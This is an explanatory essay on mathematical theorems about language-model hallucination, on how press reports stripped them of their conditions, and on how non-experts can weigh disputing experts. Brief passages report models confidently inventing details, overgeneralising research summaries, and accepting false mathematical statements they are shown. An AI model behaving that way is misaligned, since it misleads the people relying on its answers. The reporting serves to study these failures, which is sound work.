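A memory with only 2 bits per fact can accept all the facts and 25% of the falsehoods, 80% of the facts and about 10% of the falsehoods, or 45% of the facts and 1% of the falsehoods. It could also reject everything, which takes no memory. But if it must recognise some facts and never accept a falsehood, the memory needed per fact grows without limit as the number of possible statements grows.

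### Why the best memory can be confidently wrong

The choice among these errors depends on how training penalises them. Guo and Li use log loss, a standard penalty for probabilities, in which a score of x costs −ln x if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. They prove that exactly one pattern of scores makes the best use of limited memory under this loss. Every fact gets the same score, x\*. Most falsehoods get 0, but a fraction q\* of them also get x\*, and

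bits per fact = log₂(1/q\*).

With 2 bits per fact, the memory can rule out three quarters of the falsehoods with certainty. It can't distinguish the remaining quarter from facts, so it must give both the same score. That score can't be 0, because scoring a fact 0 carries an infinite penalty. If training gives facts and falsehoods equal total weight, the best shared score is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8.

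A confidence threshold can't remove these errors. An assistant that abstains when the score is below 0.9 will abstain on every fact, and one that abstains only below 0.7 will accept every lookalike.

However, the score of 0.8 is high only because facts had half of the total weight in training. If falsehoods outweighed facts by 1,000 to 1, the best shared score would be 1/(1 + 250), or about 0.4%. The model would be no better at telling facts from lookalikes, but it would not be confident about either. And if accepting a falsehood were penalized far more than forgetting a fact, the best use of 2 bits could be to forget 55% of the facts and accept only 1% of the falsehoods. So the theorem shows that abstaining is a poor use of memory for log loss, but not for every loss. For other losses, it gives the share of facts the model must forget in order to abstain.

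### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers trained from scratch. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, out of about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible. At each training step, a model scored all the facts and an equal number of fresh random strings. An exact list of the facts would take about 58 bits per string. The middle-sized model had one parameter per string and stored roughly 2 bits in each parameter, so it held only about 2 bits per string.

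Most non-facts scored near 0, but some scored as high as the facts, as the theorem predicts. The separation between the scores for facts and non-facts carried about 12% more information than the minimum needed for the same losses. When Guo and Li gave facts more weight in training, the models recognised facts better but also accepted many more falsehoods. When they gave facts little weight, the scores spread out instead of settling at two values, a result the theorem does not predict.

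They also tested Qwen3.5-2B, an open language model with 2 billion parameters. They froze the model and trained only a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) to recognise 10,000 items, which were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Each false ISBN had a genuine four-digit beginning and a correct check digit. In all twelve runs, some false numbers scored as high as the true ones, and the information was 14–22% above the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster, but ISBNs came no closer to the minimum than random numbers did.

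These models only scored strings. They didn't answer questions and had no option to say "I don't know". Their training data also included falsehoods labelled as false, which are rare in ordinary pretraining text.

### Patterns and sparsity

The theorem assumes that the facts have no pattern. A pattern saves memory: a model that has learned that Ann is Bob's sibling doesn't need to store separately that Bob is Ann's. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* using invented relations of this kind. From 360 facts upwards, a transformer could memorise these facts with less width than it needed for the same number of unrelated facts.

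It also assumes that facts are sparse among plausible claims. When Guo and Li shrank the set of plausible claims until facts made up 3% of it, their small models stayed within 20% of the minimum, but when facts made up 30%, the gap was 40–45%. Sparsity also depends on the question. For a person already known to be in its data, a model needs only log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits to store an exact birthday. To reject birthday claims about everyone else, it must also store whose birthdays it has learned, and there are vastly many possible names.

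### How much can a model store?

Limited memory can explain a model's errors only if the model runs short of it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter, so the figure depends on the task and the training.

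Basareh and colleagues found that the width a one-layer transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The model's capacity looks enormous because their count of its size leaves out the table that holds a list of numbers for each person, place or relation. For their largest dataset, this table contained 99% of all the parameters. When they included it, all datasets of 1,560 facts or more gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

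At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, though their estimate is based on word counts. The largest models have more than a hundred times as many parameters, so they should have ample room for well-known facts, but obscure facts may still not fit. Basareh and colleagues cite an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters, but they suspect that with longer training it would take fewer.

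Real training also uses this capacity inefficiently. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful text with seven parts of junk, the model's capacity for facts it saw 100 times fell by a factor of 20. When they put a marker in front of the useful text, much like naming its source, the capacity fell only by a factor of 2. Guo and Li add that grammar and general patterns compete with isolated facts for storage, and that models learn the patterns first. The memory left for isolated facts could therefore be very small even in a large model, but they don't measure this in a large model.

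### Too little room, or too little learning?

The theorem concerns the bits a model has stored about the facts, not the bits it has room for. Guo and Li state this clearly, but it weakens the claim that limited capacity causes hallucination. Their larger adapters had about 21 parameters per fact and stored only about 0.17 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for adapters on a similar model. At that rate, Guo and Li's adapters would have had room for about 42 bits per fact, while an exact list of their random numbers needs only about 31 bits per fact. So the adapters probably made errors because they had learned too little, not because they were full.

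Too little repetition probably explains the false answers in an experiment by Pan and colleagues, which Guo and Li cite as an example of limited capacity. The researchers trained a model with 253 million parameters on 400,000 invented profiles. On people who appeared four times, the model reached only about 40% accuracy, and it made up false details instead of declining to answer. At 2 bits per parameter, it had room for more than 1,200 bits per profile, whereas one of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies contains fewer than 60.

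Evidence from the largest models is mixed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, they could not reliably recall 25–33% of them. The researchers asked about each fact in four ways, two of which reversed the question. Reasoning let models recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. More storage would not fix these failures to recall stored facts. However, facts from Wikipedia are comparatively easy to store, because they tend to appear often in training text.

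Storage may matter more for obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of Pine AI tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on increasingly obscure questions. Accuracy rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size. When asked about computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name both their field and a real piece of their work. These results are what we would expect if storage were the limit. But Li also cites research in which larger models learned facts more effectively, so their advantage may come partly from needing fewer repetitions to learn a fact.

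### Looking facts up

A model doesn't have to keep every fact in its parameters. In retrieval, software searches an outside store, such as a database or the web, and adds what it finds to the prompt. Guo and Li accept that memory is then no longer the limiting factor. The 10,000 ISBNs in their experiment would fit in a text file of about 130 kilobytes, and a simple search of it would give the right answer for every number, true or false. *T1* (2025) proves a similar result for checking sums. The memory needed to memorise the whole table of sums grows rapidly with the size of the table, but a model that can call a calculator doesn't need to memorise any of it.

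Databases already use Bloom filters in this way. Before a slow search of the disk, the filter checks whether an item might be there. If the filter wrongly accepts the item, the database wastes a search but still gives the right answer, because the answer comes from the disk. A chatbot could likewise treat its confidence in a claim as a reason to look it up rather than assert it.

With retrieval, the answer depends on the store and the search instead of the model's memory. The store may lack the fact or contain an error, the search may return a page about someone with the same name, and the model may misread the right page. Retrieval also doesn't help when a chatbot is confident enough to skip the search, and under Guo and Li's theorem it can be just as confident about a lookalike as about a fact.

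## What happens to a theorem on its way to the public?

Most people read about these theorems in headlines, after several writers have shortened them. Press reports have claimed that OpenAI admits hallucinations are inevitable, that mathematics rules out useful AI agents, and that a proof shows no model can ever stop hallucinating. All three claims are based on real papers but omit some of the theorems' conditions. Sometimes the researchers themselves left those conditions out.

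### How a denial became an admission

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues named three works that had argued that hallucinations are inevitable: the paper by Xu and colleagues, a 2024 article in Scientific American, and Nature's 2025 news feature *AI hallucinations can’t be stopped*. They answered that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". In OpenAI's blog post the next day, they listed "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions and replied, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain."

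The same list includes the statement "Accuracy will never reach 100%", on the grounds that some questions are unanswerable. The two statements are compatible. If 10 questions out of 100 are unanswerable, a model that answers the other 90 correctly and declines to answer those 10 has an accuracy of 90% and no hallucinations. But a reader who counts every response that isn't correct as a hallucination will take the statement about accuracy as an admission that models will always hallucinate.

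That may have happened at TechCrunch two days later. Ha (2025), in *Are bad incentives to blame for AI hallucinations?*, quoted OpenAI's description of hallucinations as a "fundamental challenge" and added that the company acknowledges it is "one that will never be completely eliminated". The blog post doesn't contain the second phrase. The rest of the article fairly explains how tests reward guessing.

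In Futurism's *OpenAI Realizes It Made a Terrible Mistake*, Tangermann attributed a different admission to OpenAI, that the whole industry had made "a grave structural error" in training. Kalai and colleagues do blame training and evaluation for rewarding guesses, but "grave structural error" is Tangermann's wording. He also reported OpenAI's "straightforward fix", so his readers could conclude that the problem was correctable.

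Computerworld reported the opposite on 18 September. In *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws*, Swain (2025) wrote that language models "will always produce hallucinations" and that better engineering cannot solve this. The headline and opening paragraphs mention neither base models nor abstention. Yet Swain quotes the line "ChatGPT also hallucinates" from the same blog post in which OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable.

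Swain's version of the mathematics has the same gap. It gives the error rate as "at least twice the IIV misclassification rate", where IIV stands for Is-It-Valid, and leaves out the terms that the theorem subtracts, including the one that allows for abstention. By this version, a model that always answers "I don't know" would make errors 100% of the time. (Kalai and colleagues use the short formula in their own introduction, but with a symbol meaning "approximately at least", and they give the full one later.)

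Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) then cited Computerworld and told readers that OpenAI had said "there is no way" AI will ever stop hallucinating. A university library guide, Illinois Tech's *hallucinations are inherent to ai*, lists Swain's article among its references. A student could find the claim there, with a reference, and have little reason to suspect that OpenAI had denied it.

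A web page from the business school IMD uses the OpenAI paper by Kalai and colleagues to explain why a model invents financial figures. It then calls hallucination "a Gödelian inevitability", although the paper's argument doesn't use Gödel's theorem. IMD does acknowledge that a system can say "I don't know" instead, an exception that Swain's opening left out.

### When a co-author says "inevitable"

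In November 2026, Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers behind the preprint, used the disputed word himself. "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset," he said in *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, a Georgia Tech article about his work. He added that until a model has seen all the information in the world, there is a chance it "will have to guess the answer to some questions".

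This is consistent with OpenAI's denial if "because LLMs are calibrated" is read as a condition. The theorems establish that a model calibrated to limited data will make errors about arbitrary facts, which is also the sense of the preprint's phrase "only for base models". The abstract of the *Nature* paper similarly calls some errors "unavoidable", but it is describing pretraining. OpenAI's denial covers all language models, including those trained to abstain, which are therefore no longer calibrated in this sense.

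Taken literally, though, the two statements conflict. Most people who hear "LLMs" think of ChatGPT, and the preprint reports that finished assistants may not be calibrated. A model that can decline to answer also doesn't "have to guess". Vempala knows this, since he used a model that always abstains as an example in his December 2025 talk. In the Georgia Tech article he also criticises benchmarks that encourage guessing, and says it is important to determine "to what extent this is unavoidable". He most likely shortened his own result for a general audience, much as a journalist would. His remark doesn't justify Computerworld's headline, because the theorem still doesn't apply to models that fail its conditions.

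### AI agents and the "pure" language model

Sikka and Sikka claim in the abstract of their preprint that language models can't carry out or verify tasks "beyond a certain complexity". Wired featured the paper in January 2026, and Futurism followed with a headline calling agents "Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work". The headline omits the complexity threshold, and "functional work" would include tasks as simple as booking a train ticket.

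Futurism restored the threshold in the article but described it as "pretty low". The paper doesn't show that the threshold is low, and one of its own examples wouldn't fit in a prompt. Futurism did mention that the paper had not been peer-reviewed.

Speaking to Wired about language models, Vishal Sikka said, "There is no way they can be reliable." But he also said that the paper concerns "a pure LLM" and that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". The second remark matters a great deal for agents, which can call other programs. Futurism printed that remark in the last paragraph of an article whose headline it undermines.

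In June 2026, the Financial Express published an opinion piece that takes a harder line than Sikka. Its writer accepts that retrieval, larger models and chains of agents "move the ceiling upward" but says, "They do not remove it." The writer argues that a model has to decide when to use a tool, and one that can't recognise its own limits "may not know when to reach for the calculator".

This worry is reasonable, and Sikka's remark about components doesn't address it. But a developer can write ordinary software that sends every sum to a calculator, so the decision isn't left to the model.

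The writer claims that, by the time hierarchy theorem, an overloaded model "does not recognise the shortfall". The theorem does not imply this, since a machine that runs out of time could print "I ran out of time". The writer's illustration, that a thousand-piece jigsaw takes longer than a ten-piece one, is also misleading. It shows only that larger inputs need more work, while the theorem compares different time limits for inputs of the same size.

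The piece then recommends combining models with conventional software and human experts. This is close to what Sikka had told Wired, so the practical advice changed little even though the claim about the mathematics had become stronger.

### A proof loses its name

The third claim began with an overstated title. Xu and colleagues called their paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*, but they listed limitations that later reports rarely mention. They acknowledge that the proof "does not account for hallucinations on problems within LLMs' computational capabilities", so it can't explain why a chatbot gets an easy question wrong. They also believe that hallucination has several kinds of cause.

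The headline of Scientific American's 2024 article *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* makes a stronger claim than the text. The subheading softens it to "Some amount of chatbot hallucination is inevitable", and the article explains that the proof concerns solvable problems beyond a model's abilities. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, an outside expert quoted in the article, thought the proof appeared accurate but was too broad to explain particular errors. He pointed out that models also hallucinate on simple requests.

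The largest overstatement in the article comes from Xu and colleagues themselves, whom the magazine quoted accurately. They wrote in an email that for any language model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn", but their theorem shows only that each model fails in some formal world, which may not be ours.

The article describes Kalai and Vempala's theorem less accurately. It presents calibration as a process of adjusting a model to favour certain outputs, and according to an editor's note, an earlier version had confused calibration with alignment. In the theorem, calibration is a property that a model can have whether or not anybody adjusted it. A reader of the article might think that developers cause hallucinations by tuning a finished model, whereas in the theorem the problem arises in pretraining.

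By September 2026, Voss (2026) had written in *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, on the website Auton AI News, that "A 2025 mathematical proof" had shown that hallucinations cannot be fully eliminated in current designs, but gave no author or title for the proof. The description could refer to the OpenAI preprint, a later version of the paper by Xu and colleagues, or something else. Voss says that the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites the proof, but links only to the report as a whole.

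Readers can't look up the assumptions of an unnamed proof. Voss claims that no guardrail or further training can bring the hallucination rate to zero "because the probabilistic generation process itself is the source". This doesn't match either of the proofs Voss might mean. The diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues also works for a program that uses no randomness, and they exempt models that draw on outside tools from their general theorem. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that never hallucinates. The opening summary of Voss's article also puts the cost of checking AI output at roughly $14,200 per employee per year, but the article gives no source or calculation. Two sentences appear twice almost word for word, so it seems nobody edited the text closely.

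### Where exaggeration enters

Petroc Sumner and colleagues studied this question for health research in a 2014 *BMJ* paper. They compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the original journal articles and 668 news stories. They looked for advice, causal claims and conclusions about humans that went further than the journal articles did.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the press release had it | News stories with it, if the press release did not |
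|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans inferred from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since a researcher who overstates a result in a press release may do the same in an interview. It also measured exaggeration against the journal article, so it would miss an overstatement in a paper's own title, such as *Hallucination is Inevitable*.

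The OpenAI case resembles the last column of the table. In its blog post, which served as the press release, OpenAI explicitly denied the claim that Computerworld then reported. A clear statement from the source evidently isn't always enough to prevent misreporting, at least when the same page contains a sentence about accuracy that seems to contradict it.

Language models now write many summaries of research, and they can lose qualifications too. For a 2025 paper in *Royal Society Open Science*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions that had become broader, such as "the treatment worked for these patients" turning into "the treatment works". ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times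 as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people. Most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

Developers have since replaced the models in that test, so the rates may no longer hold, and the test used reports of empirical research rather than proofs. But turning "base models hallucinate" into "language models hallucinate" is the same kind of mistake. Anyone who asks a chatbot to summarise one of these theorems should check whether the summary includes the theorem's conditions.

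### Who gains from each version

OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so it benefits if customers believe that hallucinations are solvable. It also benefits if they blame hallucinations on benchmarks that the whole industry uses. In the blog post where it denies that hallucinations are inevitable, OpenAI also advertises GPT-5 as having "significantly fewer hallucinations". Kalai has since co-founded an AI safety nonprofit, and Vempala works at a university, but OpenAI employed the other researchers when they wrote the preprint.

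Other companies benefit from the opposite message. In Scientific American, Amr Awadallah, the chief executive of Vectara, argued that models must make things up because they can't store all their training data. His company was developing a hallucination detector and a chatbot that looks up its answers in news articles. A year later, BigDATAwire (2025) reported a more technical version of his argument, in which models compress text beyond a limit of 12.5% and so lose perfect recall, and called it an "inevitable conclusion" that fabrication is a feature of such systems. But a model that has lost a detail can still decline to answer, so imperfect recall alone doesn't force it to give a false one.

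Vishal Sikka founded VianAI Systems, which sells AI software to businesses and is listed beside his name on the preprint. Customers are more likely to buy added components if they believe that a language model is unreliable on its own and that such components can fix it. His argument should be judged on its mathematics, but it helps to know about this commercial interest when a news story describes him only as a former chief technology officer of SAP.

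Tangermann's article *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds* reports Wei Xing's argument that users would leave if ChatGPT declined to answer even 30% of their questions. This was a prediction, but "finds" in the headline makes it sound like a result. The headline also omits Xing's exception for systems that run critical business operations, where a wrong answer costs more than the extra computing needed to avoid it.

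News outlets also have a reason to exaggerate, since "OpenAI admits" is a more striking headline than "OpenAI denies". It is less clear that exaggeration helps, since Sumner and colleagues found little evidence that the exaggerated press releases in their study received more news coverage than the others.

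## Whom and what can a non-specialist trust when experts disagree?

Two people can read the same proof and disagree about what it shows, and a reader who doesn't know the mathematics can't check which of them is right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked whether such a reader can still have good reasons to trust one side more. He listed five possible kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people able to judge expertise (including degrees and other credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

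Arguments are the hardest of these to use, because a novice usually can't tell whether a technical premise is true or whether it supports the conclusion. But a novice can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, Goldman takes that as some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are weak evidence, because skilled debaters give them too.

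In a dispute about hallucination, a non-specialist can ask each side whether a program that always replies "I don't know" is making errors. Someone who counts that reply as an error has at least revealed which definition they are using, while someone who just repeats that the mathematics is settled hasn't answered the question.

### When does a second expert add anything?

A majority of ten experts to two does not necessarily settle a question, because some of the ten may only be repeating what another believes. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They are right exactly as often as he is, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

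Suppose a specialist accepts 80% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones. If a claim initially seemed as likely to be true as false, her acceptance raises its probability to 80%. If a second specialist with the same record independently reaches the same view, the probability rises to about 94%. It stays at 80% if he merely repeats what she said, or if he agrees with her only some of the time but is equally likely to do so whether she is right or wrong. His agreement adds evidence only if he would have had some chance of noticing her mistake.

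The websites that repeated Computerworld's headline about OpenAI therefore count as one source. A paper's co-authors also count as roughly one source. Kalai and Vempala's review of Miao and Kearns' paper gives some assurance that the experiments treated the theorem fairly, but it isn't an independent opinion of the theorem. The work on breadth provides better evidence, because Charikar and Pabbaraju independently reached an impossibility result similar to that of Kalavasis and colleagues, using a different definition. Goldman also gives weight to someone who starts from another expert's argument, looks for objections to it and ends up agreeing. For a theorem, that means someone who has worked through the proof.

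### Records in the wrong subject

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. A person whose predictions keep coming true must know something that others don't, even if nobody else understands the method.

Claims about hallucination theorems seldom come with a date on which they can be checked. "Hallucination is inevitable" would be true even if every model erred only once in a trillion answers, so no outcome can count against the person who said it. A commentator builds a useful track record by making predictions that could turn out wrong, for instance that no model will get below a 10% error rate on a named test by a given date.

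Success in one field is poor evidence of expertise in another. A successful company shows that its founder can judge markets and hire well, and a prize in physics shows skill in physics, but neither required checking a proof in learning theory. Even a closely related record can mislead. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that if your new brake pads work, you know your mechanic can replace brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a good chatbot is evidence that its makers can build chatbots, but only weak evidence that they are right about what a theorem rules out.

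When experts judge questions outside their own field, philosophers call it epistemic trespassing. This is easy to do here because applying a theorem to chatbots takes two kinds of expertise. A learning theorist can say whether the theorem's conclusion follows from its assumptions. The engineers who built a particular chatbot may know much better whether it meets those assumptions, because that depends on its training data and users. Either expert can end up judging the other's question as confidently as their own.

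Experts' interests are easier to discover than their track records. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded analyses reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That gap is a reason to be wary of sponsored claims as a group, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong. In the debate over hallucination, both sides include companies with something to sell, so comparing interests often doesn't help a reader choose between them. Goldman adds that a whole research field may share a bias, for example if its members overstate their evidence to outsiders to attract funding.

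Levy argues that these criteria fail just when people need them most. In a long dispute, each side has impressive degrees and allies, and accuses the other of bias. Deciding how independent the allies are, or whose bias is worse, takes detailed knowledge of the field, which a novice lacks. He thinks people can use the criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so someone who starts with bad sources will end up with more of them.

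This objection is strong for Levy's main examples, climate change and COVID, where the evidence is a huge number of measurements. Disputes about theorems are easier to assess because the definitions and assumptions often fit on a page, and the disagreement may concern only one of them. Levy grants that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding an answer, since one can start from what both sides accept.

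### An equation about nothing

People without mathematical training may also rate a claim more highly because it contains mathematics. Eriksson tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (2012). He had moved from pure mathematics to social science, where he felt that researchers often held mathematics in too much awe. He recruited 200 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research.

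Each participant rated the quality of two real abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers. Eriksson added a sentence with an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects" to one of the two, chosen at random. He had adapted the sentence from a paper on reaction times, and it made no sense in either abstract.

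| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The overall effect on ratings is small compared with its variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of 21 points. Only sixteen people had medical degrees, too few to tell whether the equation impressed them. Experience of reading research didn't help, since the equation swayed the most experienced readers, who had read over 100 reports, at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

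Eriksson didn't test whether a lack of mathematical skill was the reason, and people with science degrees may differ in other ways. He cites a similar 2008 result by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological phenomena more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

One online experiment with short abstracts can't show how much more convincing the words "mathematically proven" make a headline about chatbots. But it gives readers a reason to reread the article without those words and check whether the rest still supports the claim.

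### What publication certifies

A journal or conference that accepts a paper gives the kind of appraisal Goldman describes. Kalai and Vempala's theorem appeared at STOC, and the later one by Kalai and colleagues in *Nature*. STOC's committee has a few months to choose among hundreds of submissions. It looks for results that are new, important and believable, but it doesn't guarantee that somebody has verified every line. *Nature* sends a paper to a few referees and also considers how much the paper will interest scientists in other fields. The journal announced in June 2025 that it would publish the referees' reports for all newly submitted papers it accepts, so readers can increasingly see what the referees questioned.

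A preprint can be posted without anyone having checked it, though it may be just as correct as a journal article. The OpenAI researchers' main result was as true in September 2025 as when *Nature* published it in April 2026. Acceptance by a journal makes it more likely that the proof is sound, but gives much less support to interpretations of the proof in a newspaper or even in the paper's own title.

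In a 2008 blog post, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson listed ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. He uses them to decide which papers deserve a close reading. A reader can check several of them with little mathematics. The paper may ignore earlier work, spend pages on textbook material, dwell on its own practical or philosophical importance, or become vaguer by the end. Another sign is that the paper doesn't use TeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians prefer, but this is less useful now because a chatbot can typeset a wrong paper in TeX within seconds.

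The most useful warning sign for theorems about AI is that the same method would also prove something much stronger, perhaps something false. Aaronson described this sign for papers that claim to solve famous open problems, where the proof is usually wrong. The proofs about hallucination are mostly sound, and problems arise when people apply them to the real world. So this sign is worth looking for in how a theorem is applied as well as in its proof.

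### Dr. Ingenia's impossible task

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a far larger claim than any about hallucination. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, published that December in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior*, they say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that it is possible in principle but would take more computation than is feasible. They infer that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

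The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues give her perfect data and let her use any machine learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her data consist of situations paired with what a person did in each. She must find a program, within a given length limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance. If 5 out of 100 possible responses would be suitable, choosing at random succeeds 5% of the time, and her program only has to do a little better. She can't manage even this, which seems damning.

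The argument that she can't relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive a stream of inputs, each with the answer 0 or 1. You know that either some short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to decide which is true. This problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge family of scheduling and routing problems. Most experts believe no such methods exist.

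Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning machine that did her job. You could feed it the stream from Perfect-vs-Chance. If it produced a program that predicted the answers better than a coin flip, you would know they were predictable, and if it didn't, you would know they weren't. Her machine would quickly solve a problem that is believed to have no fast solution, so if that belief is right, the machine can't exist.

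Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Dr. Ingenia's machine only has to work on human behaviour, but the stream in Perfect-vs-Chance needn't resemble it. The article uses D for both. Where it introduces the task, D is the distribution of human situations and responses. In the proof, D is any distribution from which a fast program could draw samples, including the output of ciphers designed to be unpredictable. Just as a person can learn French without being able to break every code, a machine could succeed with the first D and fail with the second.

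Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can work if D means any such distribution. The theorem then means that some patterns are too hard to learn from examples, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also gives a test that requires no complexity theory, which is to replace "human behaviour" throughout the proof with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of pictures. No step of the proof changes, so it would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it in 2012. One might reply that the network somehow succeeded at an intractable task, so Guerzhoy offers an even simpler replacement, which is learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would show that this is intractable too, which is a very clear example of Aaronson's sign, because the task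 is certainly tractable.

One could defend the proof by arguing that human behaviour is so varied that it is almost arbitrary. Guerzhoy answers that human behaviour is highly structured (people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess), and that a proof that it is almost arbitrary would be very interesting but isn't in the article.

Another possible defence of the argument is that some human data must be unlearnable, because people can carry out any procedure, including the scrambling steps of a cipher. But people do long procedures with pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include their notes. No learner can predict messages encrypted with a secret key that is missing from the data, but Guerzhoy calls that obvious, and it doesn't show whether a machine could learn ordinary behaviour.

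Any repaired proof would also have to account for learning methods' built-in preferences for some patterns over others. Networks designed for images, for example, learn natural images easily but would do badly on arbitrary data. People may never find the right preferences for human-like behaviour, but as far as Guerzhoy knows, nobody has proved that finding them is mathematically impossible. He adds that he hasn't proved the opposite either, so he considers the difficulty of building human-like AI by learning an open question.

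The easiest criteria to apply would have misled an outsider here. Van Rooij and five co-authors had a peer-reviewed article, with 24 citations according to one university's research page, while Guerzhoy had a single-author preprint. But six co-authors aren't six independent checks, and a citation may come from a critic.

Guerzhoy's reply deserves more weight because it is specific. He identifies the pages where D changes its meaning, and anyone can try the ImageNet replacement. Even before he wrote it, an outsider could have noticed that the proof uses no fact about people. An outsider could also have compared the published abstract with a February 2024 report on a talk by van Rooij in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature. The report's version of the theorem includes the condition "without additional assumptions on the class of models", which the abstract omits.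 That difference could have led the reader to ask what happens under additional assumptions, which every practical learning method makes in some form.

### Asking a chatbot, or Lean

The simplest way to check a proof by machine is to ask a chatbot whether it is right, but chatbots tend to accept what they are told. For the 2025 benchmark *BrokenMath*, researchers altered competition problems so that the statements to be proved were false. GPT-5 accepted the false statements least often of the models tested, but still did so 29% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a reader who can't follow the proof can't tell when the chatbot is wrong.

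Asking a chatbot for something the reader can check is safer than asking for its approval, which the reader has to take on trust. The chatbot might produce a small example in which the conclusion fails, or point to the first line that uses a particular assumption. If it had suggested replacing human behaviour with brightness in Dr. Ingenia's problem, a reader could have judged the suggestion without trusting the chatbot.

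Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, step by step. It builds on an idea from about a century ago, when David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from earlier ones (Nesterov, 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*). Nesterov, a mathematics student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article written strictly this way. So a person or, increasingly, an AI system has to translate the ordinary proof for Lean.

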